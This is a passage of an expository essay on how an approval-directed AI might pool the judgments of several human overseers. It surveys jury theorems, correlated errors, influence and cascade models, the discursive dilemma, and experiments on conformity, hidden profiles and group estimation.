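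A majority can also be less accurate than its best member when judges differ in ability. If Hugh is right 80 per cent of the time and ten trustees are each right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of the 11 is right about 79 per cent of the time. It would take twelve such trustees for the majority to be right more often than Hugh. This favours a lone overseer only if somebody can tell that he is the better judge, and *Jury Theorems* treats uncertainty about who is competent as one of the main reasons for keeping a group large.

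A secret ballot stops the trustees from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their votes independent, because they may all have read the same misleading document. Suppose they all rely on Arthur's summary, which is fair three times in four. When it is fair, each trustee has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and when it misleads, the chance falls to 30 per cent. Each trustee is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but a majority of 11 is now right only 71 per cent of the time. No panel, however large, can get past 75 per cent, because a larger panel is more certain to be wrong when the summary misleads. A later version of the theorem, designed for shared evidence of this kind, supports Condorcet's conclusion that bigger groups do better, but not his conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

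Discussion creates more of this dependence, since people who share what they know then reason from the same material. But it can also make each of them more accurate. Suppose discussion leads the trustees to copy one person half the time, as before, but also raises each one's accuracy. The panel matches the silent vote's 75 per cent once individual accuracy rises from 60 to a little over 65 per cent, and it reaches 81 per cent if individual accuracy rises to 70. So a loss of independence doesn't by itself show that Hugh should keep the trustees apart. That depends on whether they can learn from one another, and they have less to learn if they already share the same background and evidence.

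Even people who all want the right answer may not vote for what they believe. A trustee who thinks the programme is sound might notice that her vote matters only if the other ten split five against five. In that case five competent colleagues disagree with her, which could be reason enough to vote the other way. If everybody reasoned like this, nobody could learn from the votes what anyone had found out. But the reasoning assumes that the others vote sincerely, so it fails if they reason the same way. Many people also care about voting honestly. Arthur could also avoid the problem by predicting what each trustee believes rather than how she would vote.

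### Correlated errors and copies of one overseer

Hugh's trustees could also estimate the chance of success as a percentage and let Arthur take the average. Suppose there are *n* of them and each one's error has two parts. The first is a bias *b* that all of them share on every question, such as a habit of trusting confident foreign partners. The second varies from question to question, with variance σ² and with correlation ρ between any two judges. The expected squared error of the average is

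*b*² + σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

The second term comes from adding the *n* judges' errors. The variance of the sum contains *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², and averaging divides this variance by *n*².

If ρ is zero, the second term is σ²/*n*, which shrinks towards nothing as the panel grows. If ρ is positive, the panel is only as precise as a smaller number of independent judges, namely

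*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

For 11 judges whose errors have a correlation ρ of 0.3, the effective number of independent judges is 11/4, or 2.75. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, about 3.3 here, so a hundred more judges would add only about half an independent judge. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this equivalence between many dependent sources and a few independent ones, focusing on normally distributed errors.

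The following table shows the formulas' results when the judges share a bias of 10 percentage points and the rest of each judge's error has a standard deviation of 20 points. The last column is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Panel | Effective number of judges | Error from bias (*b*²) | Error from variance | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh alone | 1 | 100 | 400 | 22.4 |
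| 11 independent judges | 11 | 100 | 36 | 11.7 |
| 11 judges, ρ = 0.3 | 2.75 | 100 | 145 | 15.7 |
| 11 near-copies of Hugh, ρ = 0.9 | 1.1 | 100 | 364 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 independent judges | 1,000 | 100 | 0.4 | 10.0 |

Eleven near-copies of Hugh provide as much evidence as 1.1 independent judges. Pooling their judgments cancels out slips caused by his being tired on a particular afternoon, but if Hugh tends to misread a table, nearly all of them will misread it. This counts against asking many copies the same question, but not against dividing a question among them, as in Christiano's HCH.

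The squared bias is 100 in every row. A thousand independent judges who all trust confident foreign partners would produce a very precise estimate that was 10 points too high. To reduce *b*, Hugh has to find people whose biases differ from his. If he overestimates by 10 points and the nurse underestimates by 10, their average has no bias. Lu Hong and Scott Page have a well-known theorem about the value of a different kind of variety, in how people search for solutions.

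Under the formula's assumptions, averaging never does worse than picking one judge at random, because the second term is at most σ². If the judges are unequal, averaging can do worse than picking the best one. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) studies simple and weighted averages for judges who may be biased and may influence one another. A simple average can fail when some people are more likely than others to be the individual the crowd is compared with, but there is always some set of weights, fixed in advance, that makes the crowd wise. The charity would still have to know enough about its trustees to find those weights.

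Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked a panel of nine language models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the most common human label counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72.0 per cent of items, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. A majority of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

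Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but across four datasets they closed at most 11 per cent of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be more or less alike. "Correct" meant the answer most people gave, so on some of the 51 items the models may share a defensible reading that differs from the majority's. Under the same scoring, an overseer who disagreed with most people would also be marked wrong.

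### Influence among people who keep talking

The formulas so far treat the correlation as given. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model of how talking changes opinions. Each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's, and the weights never change. If everyone gives at least some weight to everyone else's opinion, they eventually agree.

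Suppose Hugh rates the move abroad at 40, the nurse at 60 and the chairman of the trustees at 80. Hugh and the nurse each put a weight of 0.5 on their own opinion, 0.2 on each other's and 0.3 on the chairman's. The chairman puts 0.8 on his own and 0.1 on each of theirs. After one exchange, Hugh's rating is 0.5 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 56, the nurse's is 62 and the chairman's is 74. After a second, their ratings are 62.6, 64.4 and 71.0. With further exchanges the ratings converge to 68, although the mean of their first ratings was 60.

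The final figure is a weighted average of the first opinions, with weights of 0.2 for Hugh, 0.2 for the nurse and 0.6 for the chairman:

0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.6 × 80 = 68.

According to lecture notes from MIT (2022), a person's influence on the eventual consensus is their "eigenvector centrality" in the table of weights. To calculate it, you add up the weight everyone puts on that person, multiplying each weight by the influence of whoever gives it. For the chairman, this gives 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.6, the figure we started with. Neither of the others trusts him more than they trust themselves, but he dominates because he changes his view less than they do in each round.

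An influence of 0.6 for the chairman would be ideal if his errors were independent of the others' and had a third of their variance. If the three judges are equally good and independent, the consensus is only as precise as an equal-weight average of 2.3 such judges, so some of their information is lost. None of them would notice the loss, because all three now sincerely say 68. The judges also count some opinions more than once. When the nurse tells Hugh 62 in the second round, her figure already includes his own 40.

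The length of the conversation can determine what happens to the money. If Hugh rates the clinic at 60 throughout, he would keep it open after one exchange, when the move abroad stands at 56, and close it after two, when the move stands at 62.6. Arthur couldn't predict this consulted overseer's verdict without knowing how long the meeting would last. Real people change how much weight they give each other's opinions, and a nurse with a good argument might persuade a stubborn chairman. She can't in DeGroot's model, because people in it share their opinions but not their reasons.

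### Information cascades

Influence can destroy information even when everybody reasons perfectly and nobody is stubborn. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives an example with two restaurants. A hundred people know that restaurant A has a 51 per cent chance of being the better one. Each also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first person's tip favoured A. That tip cancels her own, so she goes by the original odds and chooses A too. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. The third person is therefore in the same position as the second, as is everyone after, and all hundred eat at A.

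Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, working independently in the same year, named this pattern an informational cascade. Their paper *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) defines a person as being in a cascade when the best thing to do is to follow the people before them regardless of their own information. In the paper's basic model, applied to the trustees, the programme is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each trustee makes one private telephone call, which gives the right answer with probability 0.6. They then announce "yes" or "no" in turn.

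The first trustee says yes if her call was favourable and no if it wasn't. If she says yes and the second trustee's call was also favourable, he says yes. If his call was unfavourable, the two calls cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose both have said yes and the third trustee's call was unfavourable. Two yeses have a probability of 0.48 if the programme is sound and 0.28 if it isn't. Combining this with her own call, she puts the chance that it is sound at 53 per cent, so she says yes. She would also have said yes after a favourable call, so later trustees can learn nothing from her answer, and they all say yes.

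If the first two disagree, the third is back where the first began, and the process restarts. After two people there is a 48 per cent chance of a correct cascade, a 28 per cent chance of a wrong one and a 24 per cent chance of none. As the line gets longer, the chance of ending in the correct cascade approaches

*p*(*p* + 1)/(2(1 − *p* + *p*²)),

which is about 63 per cent when *p* is 0.6. The first speaker alone would have been right 60 per cent of the time. Eleven trustees with the same telephone calls and a secret vote would have been right 75 per cent of the time.

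The order of speaking can therefore settle the answer, even though it is clearly an irrelevant influence. Banerjee points out that people who didn't yet know their place in the line might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choices, because each person who follows the others does what is best for herself but deprives everyone behind her of her information. For the charity, the simplest remedy is to have every trustee write down an answer before anybody speaks.

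Another remedy is to have the trustees report what they found out. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people see their predecessors' private information as well as their actions. In that version, later people learn of an unfavourable call even if the person who made it says yes, and enough contrary evidence eventually changes the group's decision. A 0-to-100 rating gives some of the same protection. After one favourable call, a second trustee would say 50 per cent if his own call was unfavourable and 69 per cent if it was favourable, so the third could work out how the second's call had gone.

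Cascades are also fragile. The trustees may be unanimous because of two telephone calls, and a published audit of the foreign partner could change all their minds at once. So their unanimity shouldn't make Arthur confident, and it may not last until he acts. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) stress that learning from others can also pool information efficiently. The 1992 result depends on people seeing what others chose without hearing why, so it fits a show of hands better than a good committee discussion.

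### A joint verdict that contradicts its own reasons

A group can share all its evidence, vote sincerely and still fail to produce a coherent answer. Suppose Hugh, the treasurer and the secretary agree that the money should move if and only if the reports support a chance of success above 20 per cent and the charity is entitled to withdraw from the town. They vote as follows.

| | Chance above 20 per cent? | Entitled to withdraw? | Move the money? |
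|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh | yes | no | no |
| Treasurer | yes | yes | yes |
| Secretary | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person's judgments are consistent, yet a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma, a general form of a puzzle that legal scholars had found in courts with several judges. Arthur sends the money abroad if the three vote on the premises and draw the conclusion from them, but he keeps the clinic open if they vote on the conclusion directly.

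List and Pettit prove that replacing majority voting with another rule of the same general kind doesn't help. They consider rules that accept any combination of consistent individual opinions, treat all members alike, and treat all propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same supporters get the same collective answer. No such rule always produces collective judgments that are complete and consistent and include everything they imply.

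A group has to give up one of these demands. It could vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, but this treats some propositions as more basic than others, and List and Pettit point out that members may disagree about which ones are basic. It could also require a large majority for every judgment. With three propositions, guaranteeing consistency takes a majority of more than two thirds. For three people that means unanimity, and Hugh's panel isn't unanimous on any of the propositions. Or discussion might bring the members' opinions into line. If Hugh persuaded the secretary that the charity isn't entitled to withdraw, the three members could be placed in a row from most to least favourable to the move, with Hugh in the middle. Majority voting would then reproduce Hugh's opinions, which are consistent.

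The remaining option is to give one person authority, which would make Hugh a consulted overseer. This guarantees a coherent answer as long as Hugh is coherent, but it reduces the others' votes to advice. List and Pettit also describe a milder version, in which one person decides only when the group's votes conflict, and the members can appeal that decision.

Which procedure is better depends on which mistake one most wants to avoid. Suppose all three are right about each premise 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors. If both premises are true, voting on premises reaches the right conclusion 61 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for voting on the conclusion. If just one premise is true, voting on premises correctly keeps the clinic open 83 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for voting on the conclusion. A charity that fears wrongly abandoning its patients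 more than missing a good opportunity might therefore prefer to vote on the conclusion.

The same problem can arise across votes held months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, in June to raise defence spending, and in September on whether to cut spending elsewhere. The three decisions can be incompatible even if each has an honest majority. An AI that takes many actions for a panel would face such conflicts more often than a court that hears one case at a time. List and Pettit's theorem covers only yes-or-no judgments, so it would not apply to a panel that gave ratings from 0 to 100.

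### What "right" means on a question of value

Condorcet's theorem assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, which has the same title as the encyclopedia entry, call this the main metaphysical assumption of all such theorems. The assumption is reasonable for the question about the 20 per cent. But the question of whether the charity is entitled to leave the town may have no correct answer for the trustees to reach 60 per cent of the time.

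The assumption that there is a correct answer is weaker than it sounds. *Jury Theorems* allows the answer to be something a society has constructed, provided that it did so before the group decides and that the answer doesn't depend on the group's size or how it deliberates and votes. The entry also suggests that the problem in politics is often that the question is unclear. Voters in a presidential election may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. The trustees, likewise, could be voting on what the charity owes its patients or on what its donors would want. If some answer one question and some the other, the vote count doesn't measure the group's judgment on either.

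For an approval-directed AI, a panel's accuracy depends on the definition of "right". If "right" means what Hugh would conclude after reflecting alone, there is a fixed answer and the error formula applies. The trustees are then estimating Hugh's values, *b* is the average gap between their values and his, and a larger panel with different values estimates the wrong thing more precisely. If "right" means whatever this panel would agree on, the panel is 100 per cent accurate by definition. If it means what Hugh would conclude after talking to the nurse and the chairman, then 56, 62.6 and 68 are each right for a meeting of a certain length, and DeGroot's model gives no reason to prefer one length to another.

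The model still shows where 68 came from. Someone who thinks the chairman's stubbornness is no reason to close a clinic can object to the figure on that ground, without claiming that 60 was the true answer. Cascade models apply less well here. A trustee who hears two colleagues put loyalty to the town first learns something about their values, but she has a reason to set her own opinion aside only if she thinks they judge loyalty better than she does. The discursive dilemma still applies fully, because it depends only on whether the group's judgments are consistent. Three people can contradict themselves as a group about what the charity owes the town even if the question has no correct answer.

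## Experiments on questions with a known answer

In the models of averaging and cascades, people learn one another's opinions, but nobody gives a reason or worries about looking foolish. Psychologists have studied how reasons and embarrassment affect real people, mostly by asking questions with known answers so that they can count mistakes. In groups, people repeat errors they would almost never make alone, but they also solve problems that nearly all of them would get wrong alone.

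### Agreeing with a wrong majority

In the early 1950s Solomon Asch, an American psychologist, showed groups of male students a line next to three others of different lengths. Each student had to say aloud which of the three matched the first. Only one student in each group was a real participant. The others were Asch's confederates, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all named the same wrong line before the participant's turn. People who judged the lines alone erred less than 1 per cent of the time. In Asch's 1956 report, 123 participants who faced a unanimous majority answered wrongly on 36.8 per cent of those 12 rounds, though about a quarter of them never went along with the wrong answer.

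When a single confederate gave correct answers, participants made about a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. They also made far fewer errors in another version, where the dissenting confederate chose a line that was further from the truth than the majority's. A trustee who disagrees aloud may therefore help Hugh to say what he thinks, even if her own view is mistaken.

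Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955) distinguished two reasons people give in to a majority. People yield to informational influence because the others may know better, and to normative influence because they want to be accepted. To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard had some participants answer face to face and others answer anonymously from booths, by pressing a button. Participants made fewer errors in the booths but still made some, as one would expect if both kinds of influence were at work. Errors increased when groups competed for a prize for accuracy, even though copying a wrong majority makes a group less likely to win. Errors fell sharply when participants wrote down their own answer before learning anyone else's. Writing answers down first was also the simplest protection against cascades, so it seems to help people who conform out of embarrassment as well as people who reason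 perfectly.

Comparing public with private answers is still a rough way to measure the two influences. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out that earlier studies compared different people in the two settings. Participants in the private setting also answered privately while everyone else answered publicly, and this unusual arrangement may have affected them.

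Conformity, which here means moving a stated answer towards other people's because they hold it, has also been found outside the American students of the 1950s. Rod Bond and Peter Smith (1996) combined 44 close replications of Asch's experiment and found an average error rate of 25 per cent. Most of those participants were also male American students, but later experiments in Japan and in Bosnia and Herzegovina gave similar results. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and sat each with five confederates, who gave wrong answers in six of ten rounds. Participants repeated the confederates' wrong answers 33 per cent of the time. When the confederates were right, almost no participants made a mistake.

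About half of the Bern participants also earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Their error rate was 25 per cent, so a small payment reduced conformity without removing it. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues (1996) that used an eyewitness identification task. A reward for accuracy halved conformity when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. The sample was small, but informational influence would produce this pattern, because someone who badly wants the right answer will trust his own eyes if he can see clearly, and other people if he can't. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, Bazazi and colleagues found more conformity when people earned money for their own accuracy than when the group shared the reward. Hugh's question about the programme's chance of success is hard, so caring more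 about getting it right could make him more inclined to follow the aid economist.

The charity would also struggle to pick an overseer who resists pressure. In Bern, intelligence and self-esteem didn't reliably predict who would give in. Of the personality traits Franzen and Mader measured, only openness did, and they want that result replicated before anyone relies on it. Their participants were also strangers to the confederates. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a Bosnian experiment by Ušto and colleagues (2019) in which people conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group, so Hugh may find his fellow trustees harder to resist than strangers.

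After judging the lines, the Bern participants answered five political questions with yes or no. The confederates all said yes in some sessions and all said no in others. When the confederates said yes to more power for trade unions, 72 per cent of participants also said yes, compared with 29 per cent when the confederates said no. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. This figure and the 33 per cent for lines measure different things, though Franzen and Mader find them astonishingly close. The 33 per cent comes from pressure in one direction, on a task that people almost never get wrong by themselves. The 38 points are the difference between people pressed towards yes and people pressed towards no. If the pressure was equally strong both ways, it would have moved opinion by about 19 points in each direction. The participants may also have thought very little about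 these questions before. Nobody asked them again in private, so the experiment can't show whether they changed their minds or only their answers.

An older experiment by Richard Crutchfield (1955), in which participants answered anonymously, suggests that embarrassment isn't the whole explanation. Of those who judged alone, 19 per cent agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58 per cent of those under social pressure. The two groups together had fewer than a hundred people.

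### When people can give reasons

Asch's confederates never explained their answers, whereas trustees normally would. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) compared people who discussed a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes with people who read information that contradicted their opinion. Of those who talked, 38 per cent changed their opinion, against 8 per cent of those who read. The figures are imprecise because the study had only 58 participants. They also don't separate persuasion from pressure to conform, because a conversation contains both. The two are easier to separate when the question is a puzzle with a provable answer.

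The best-known puzzle of this kind is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose the E, either alone or with the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

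David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave the task to college students. About one in ten of those who worked alone solved it, compared with about three-quarters of the groups of five or six who discussed it. A vote without discussion couldn't have produced this result, because if each of five people has a 10 per cent chance of being right, a majority of them is right less than 1 per cent of the time. Only 41 per cent of groups of five, and 47 per cent of groups of six, would contain anybody able to solve the task alone. Even if that person always convinced the rest, fewer than half of the groups would have succeeded, so some groups probably worked out the answer while they talked.

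Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) explain such results with the argumentative theory of reasoning. They propose that human reasoning evolved mainly to help people convince others in arguments and judge what others tell them. When people reason alone, they look for support for what they already believe and settle for weak reasons, since nobody is there to object. They demand better reasons when someone else argues for a conclusion they reject. If a group's members disagree, the group will hear the case for both sides even if each person is one-sided. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, conclude from this that thinking alone may entrench an attitude instead of refining it. If Hugh begins his afternoon hoping to save the clinic, he may read the reports on the programme abroad mainly to find their weak points.

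Experiments like Moshman and Geil's don't test the claim about evolution, but Hugh only needs to know how people reason now. The theory also gives him no reason to consult people who agree with him. If all five trustees want to save the clinic, each will find arguments for saving it, and nobody will have a motive to examine those arguments.

People who have solved a puzzle usually sound sure of their answer, so the groups may have succeeded only because members followed whoever sounded surest. Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier (2014) tested this by having people solve reasoning problems alone and then showing them an argument for a different answer, with no sign of how confident its author was. Many who had been wrong accepted a good argument for the right answer, but hardly anyone who had been right accepted an argument for a wrong one. When people discussed the problems in groups,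 a member with the right answer could win the others over even if someone else had been more confident.

This is good evidence that arguments can lead people to the right answer, at least when it can be proved. Anyone who doubts that the 7 matters can imagine a vowel on the back of it. If the economist thinks the programme has a 10 per cent chance of success and Hugh thinks it has a 40 per cent chance, neither can give a proof of that kind. They can point to a misread table or a similar programme that failed, but they still have to judge how much such things matter, and a confident manner may then sway them more.

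### Facts that only one person knows

Discussion should help most when people know different things, but groups often fail to use what their members know. Suppose three trustees compare the clinic with the programme abroad. All three know the same two good reasons to keep the clinic. There are three equally good reasons to fund the programme, but each trustee knows only a different one of them, so each prefers the clinic. If they shared everything they knew, they would have three reasons for the programme and two for the clinic.

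Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. A secret ballot can't uncover it, because all three would vote for the clinic, and a discussion that starts with a show of hands may also end with them choosing the clinic.

Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) gave groups of four students information about three candidates for student body president. One candidate was the best given all the information. When every member had all of it, more than 80 per cent of the groups chose him. When Stasser and Titus created a hidden profile by dividing his good points among the members, fewer than a quarter of the groups chose him, although each group as a whole still had the same information.

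Chance explains part of this. If each trustee has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that only one trustee knows has a 30 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact that all three know has a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and each trustee came to the meeting preferring the clinic. The others can also confirm a shared fact, so anyone who mentions it sounds well informed.

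Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy Lauretta McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind in a meta-analysis. Groups talked far more about what everyone knew than about what only one member knew, and groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

These results don't show that Hugh would do better alone. If he knew only what one trustee knows, he would also choose the clinic. The students who succeeded had all the information before they talked, and most of them already preferred the best candidate. Arthur could give Hugh the same advantage by asking each trustee, separately and in writing, for anything the others may not know, and adding the answers to Hugh's folder. Hugh would then learn from the nurse that the bus service has stopped, even if she said nothing at the meeting. But the only person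 who knows a fact may think it unimportant and leave it out of her note as well, whereas a colleague's question might have prompted her to mention it.

### Estimates that people revise

Hugh's 40 per cent is an estimate, and experiments on estimates have produced the sharpest disagreement about whether people should influence one another. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), 144 students in Zurich, split into groups of 12, answered six questions, such as how many murders the police registered in Switzerland in 2006 (the answer was 198). Each student sat in a cubicle, and they never talked. They answered every question five times and earned money for coming close. For two questions they saw nobody else's answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw everybody's answers.

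Seeing other people's numbers made the students' estimates much more alike, but the group's combined estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. The students also became more confident, as did the people who worked in pairs in Minson and Mueller's experiment.

An identity helps to explain what went wrong. For any set of estimates,

average individual error = collective error + diversity.

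The average individual error is the mean squared distance of the estimates from the truth. The collective error is the squared distance of their mean from the truth, and diversity is their variance. Suppose 50 per cent of the foreign partner's past programmes succeeded, and the three trustees, not knowing this, guess 20, 40 and 60 per cent. Their mean is 40, so the collective error is 100, the diversity is 267 and the average individual error is 367. The trustees then see one another's guesses and change their own to 35, 40 and 45. The mean and the collective error stay the same, while the diversity falls to 17 and the average individual error to 117.

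Two trustees are now closer to the truth, and the third is no further from it. But the average is no closer, and the guesses now run from 35 to 45, which excludes the true figure of 50. Someone who consulted these three would reasonably think they had settled the matter. Lorenz and colleagues also found that as the students influenced one another, the truth moved from the middle of their estimates towards the edge. An overseer who consults others and then gives his own revised number may therefore benefit from their influence even when it doesn't improve the pooled verdict, although he could have done as well by averaging the first guesses.

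In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats, and then gave them two chances to revise. Some participants were in networks of 40. In equal networks, each person saw the average answer of four others. In star networks, one central person saw the average of the other 39, who saw only the central person's answer. People in control groups saw nobody else's answers.

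| Condition | Error of the group's mean, first answer | Error of the group's mean, last answer |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Equal network | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Star, central person's answer pulls towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, central person's answer pulls away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The errors are measured in standard deviations of people's first answers. In the equal networks, the group's mean improved in 12 of 13 trials, even though its members' answers became much more alike.

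Becker and colleagues attribute the gain to differences in how much people revised their answers. Among people equally far from their neighbours' average, those who had been more wrong tended to revise more. In DeGroot's terms, the more accurate people were slightly more stubborn, so their first answers had more influence on the result. The stubborn chairman who pulled Hugh and the nurse up to 68 would have improved the consensus if his stubbornness had come from knowing more. The correlation was modest, at 0.25, so stubbornness is only a weak sign of knowledge.

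Letting everyone hear from one prominent person is risky. In the star networks, the group did well or badly depending on whether the central person's answer moved the others toward the truth or away from it. Choosing a reliable central person in advance would also have been difficult, because accuracy on one kind of question hardly predicted accuracy on another, with average correlations below 0.05. Trustees who deal with the same charity for years may differ more consistently in skill than strangers guessing the number of sweets in a jar. The central people's own average error fell from 0.98 to 0.78, almost the same improvement as people made in the equal networks. Hugh is in a similar position if he consults many people who can't hear one another, and he avoids skewing their answers if nobody has to hear his opinion first.

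The shape of the network can't explain why the Zurich groups failed to improve, because every member received the same information about the others. But the two results may be closer than they look. Error fell by about 11 per cent in the equal networks, and Lorenz and colleagues report that collective error in Zurich also fell slightly. Only some of their tests supported that change, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

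The effect of sharing guesses also depends on the question. Guesses about large numbers usually include a few enormous ones, which raise the mean far above the typical answer. For the Swiss murders, the median first guess was 170 and the mean was 838, while the truth was 198. Showing people the mean pushes them upwards, which helps if most of them have guessed too low and harms them if they overshoot. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, 21 of the 24 sets of first guesses about counts had the mean on the same side of the median as the truth. To test whether their result depended on this, they added questions about percentages, asking some groups what percentage of people wore hats and others what percentage didn't. Only 18 of the 35 sets of first guesses about percentages had the helpful pattern, but the equal networks still improved on these questions. *The distribution of initial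 estimates moderates the effect of social influence* develops the explanation that the same exchange of numbers can help one crowd and harm another because their guesses started in different places.

Neither experiment let people say why they had chosen a number. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015), in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, were surprised by the Zurich result because earlier work had found that giving people statistics or arguments as feedback improved accuracy. In their experiment, people who discussed their estimates in an online chat room became more accurate.

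The largest test of discussion took place at a public event in Buenos Aires in 2015. For *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked an audience of 5,180 people eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds to answer each. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again individually. The main comparisons use the 280 groups, or 1,400 people, whose answer sheets were complete.

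The average of four group answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of all 1,400 first guesses. But a single group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first guesses, so the advantage appeared only when the experimenters combined several groups' answers.

The formula for correlated errors helps explain this. Discussion made group answers slightly less biased than a simple average of the members' first guesses, but it also spread the groups' answers further apart, because each group settled on its own figure. For a single group, the extra spread can cancel the benefit of the lower bias. Averaging the answers of several separate groups reduces the spread and keeps the lower bias, whereas averaging even 1,400 first guesses leaves their shared bias unchanged.

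People's private answers after the discussion were better still, with 31 per cent less error than their first guesses. Overall, the average of these private answers was more accurate than the average of the group answers. Averaging just five of them, each from a different group, gave a better estimate than averaging all 5,180 first guesses. The results from Navajas and colleagues therefore give some support to a mixture of the arrangements open to Hugh. The charity could divide its advisers into small groups that don't hear one another, let each group talk, and then ask everybody for a private estimate. Ten advisers in two groups may be too few to show the full benefit.

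A follow-up asked 100 students how their groups had reached agreement. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 on average. Following members who sounded confident averaged between 6.0 and 6.9, depending on the question, and following the members least willing to change their minds averaged at most 3.3. People may remember their discussions as more reasonable than they were. Still, seven simple rules for combining the first guesses, including taking the median and following the most confident person, were all less accurate than the groups' actual answers. Confidence seems to have played some part in the discussions, as one might expect when nobody can prove a figure.

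### A second opinion from the same person

A person reflecting alone can get some of the benefit of the wisdom of crowds by averaging their own guesses. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked for an unannounced second guess either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was usually more accurate than either guess. Averaging gave about a tenth of the benefit of averaging with another person's guess when the second guess was immediate, and about a third when it came three weeks later. The delay presumably helped because people had forgotten their first answer and drew on different memories.

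This is compatible with the small gains in the other experiments' controls. In Buenos Aires, second guesses on the questions that nobody had discussed reduced the crowd's error by less than 3 per cent, and Becker's isolated groups barely improved. Those comparisons were between a crowd's later answers and its earlier ones, while Vul and Pashler averaged each person's two answers. A second guess can be no better than the first and still improve the average, if the two are wrong in different ways.

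The formula for correlated errors shows why the benefit is small. If Hugh has the same bias and standard deviation as before, and the errors in his two guesses have a correlation of 0.9, averaging the guesses reduces his typical error from 22.4 points to 21.9. Averaging his first guess instead with that of an equally good judge who shares his bias, but whose other errors have a correlation of only 0.3 with his, reduces it to 19.0.

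Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009) told participants to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a second estimate based on those reasons. Averaging the two estimates helped more than averaging two ordinary guesses from the same person, and about half as much as averaging with somebody else's. Li and colleagues describe a related finding by Fernbach and colleagues (2013), that people took less extreme views of a policy after explaining step by step how it would work, as opposed to listing reasons for their position. The argumentative theory is compatible with both results, because it predicts trouble when people think alone as they usually do, and these instructions make them do for themselves some of what an opponent would do.

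Hugh could use both methods with little effort. He could write down 40, put the folder away for three weeks, and then spend an hour arguing that 40 must be wrong before he gives a second figure. This would fit Christiano's wish for short reflection under normal conditions, and nobody would be there to pressure him. But he still wouldn't know about the bus service unless somebody had told him.

### Questions without an answer key

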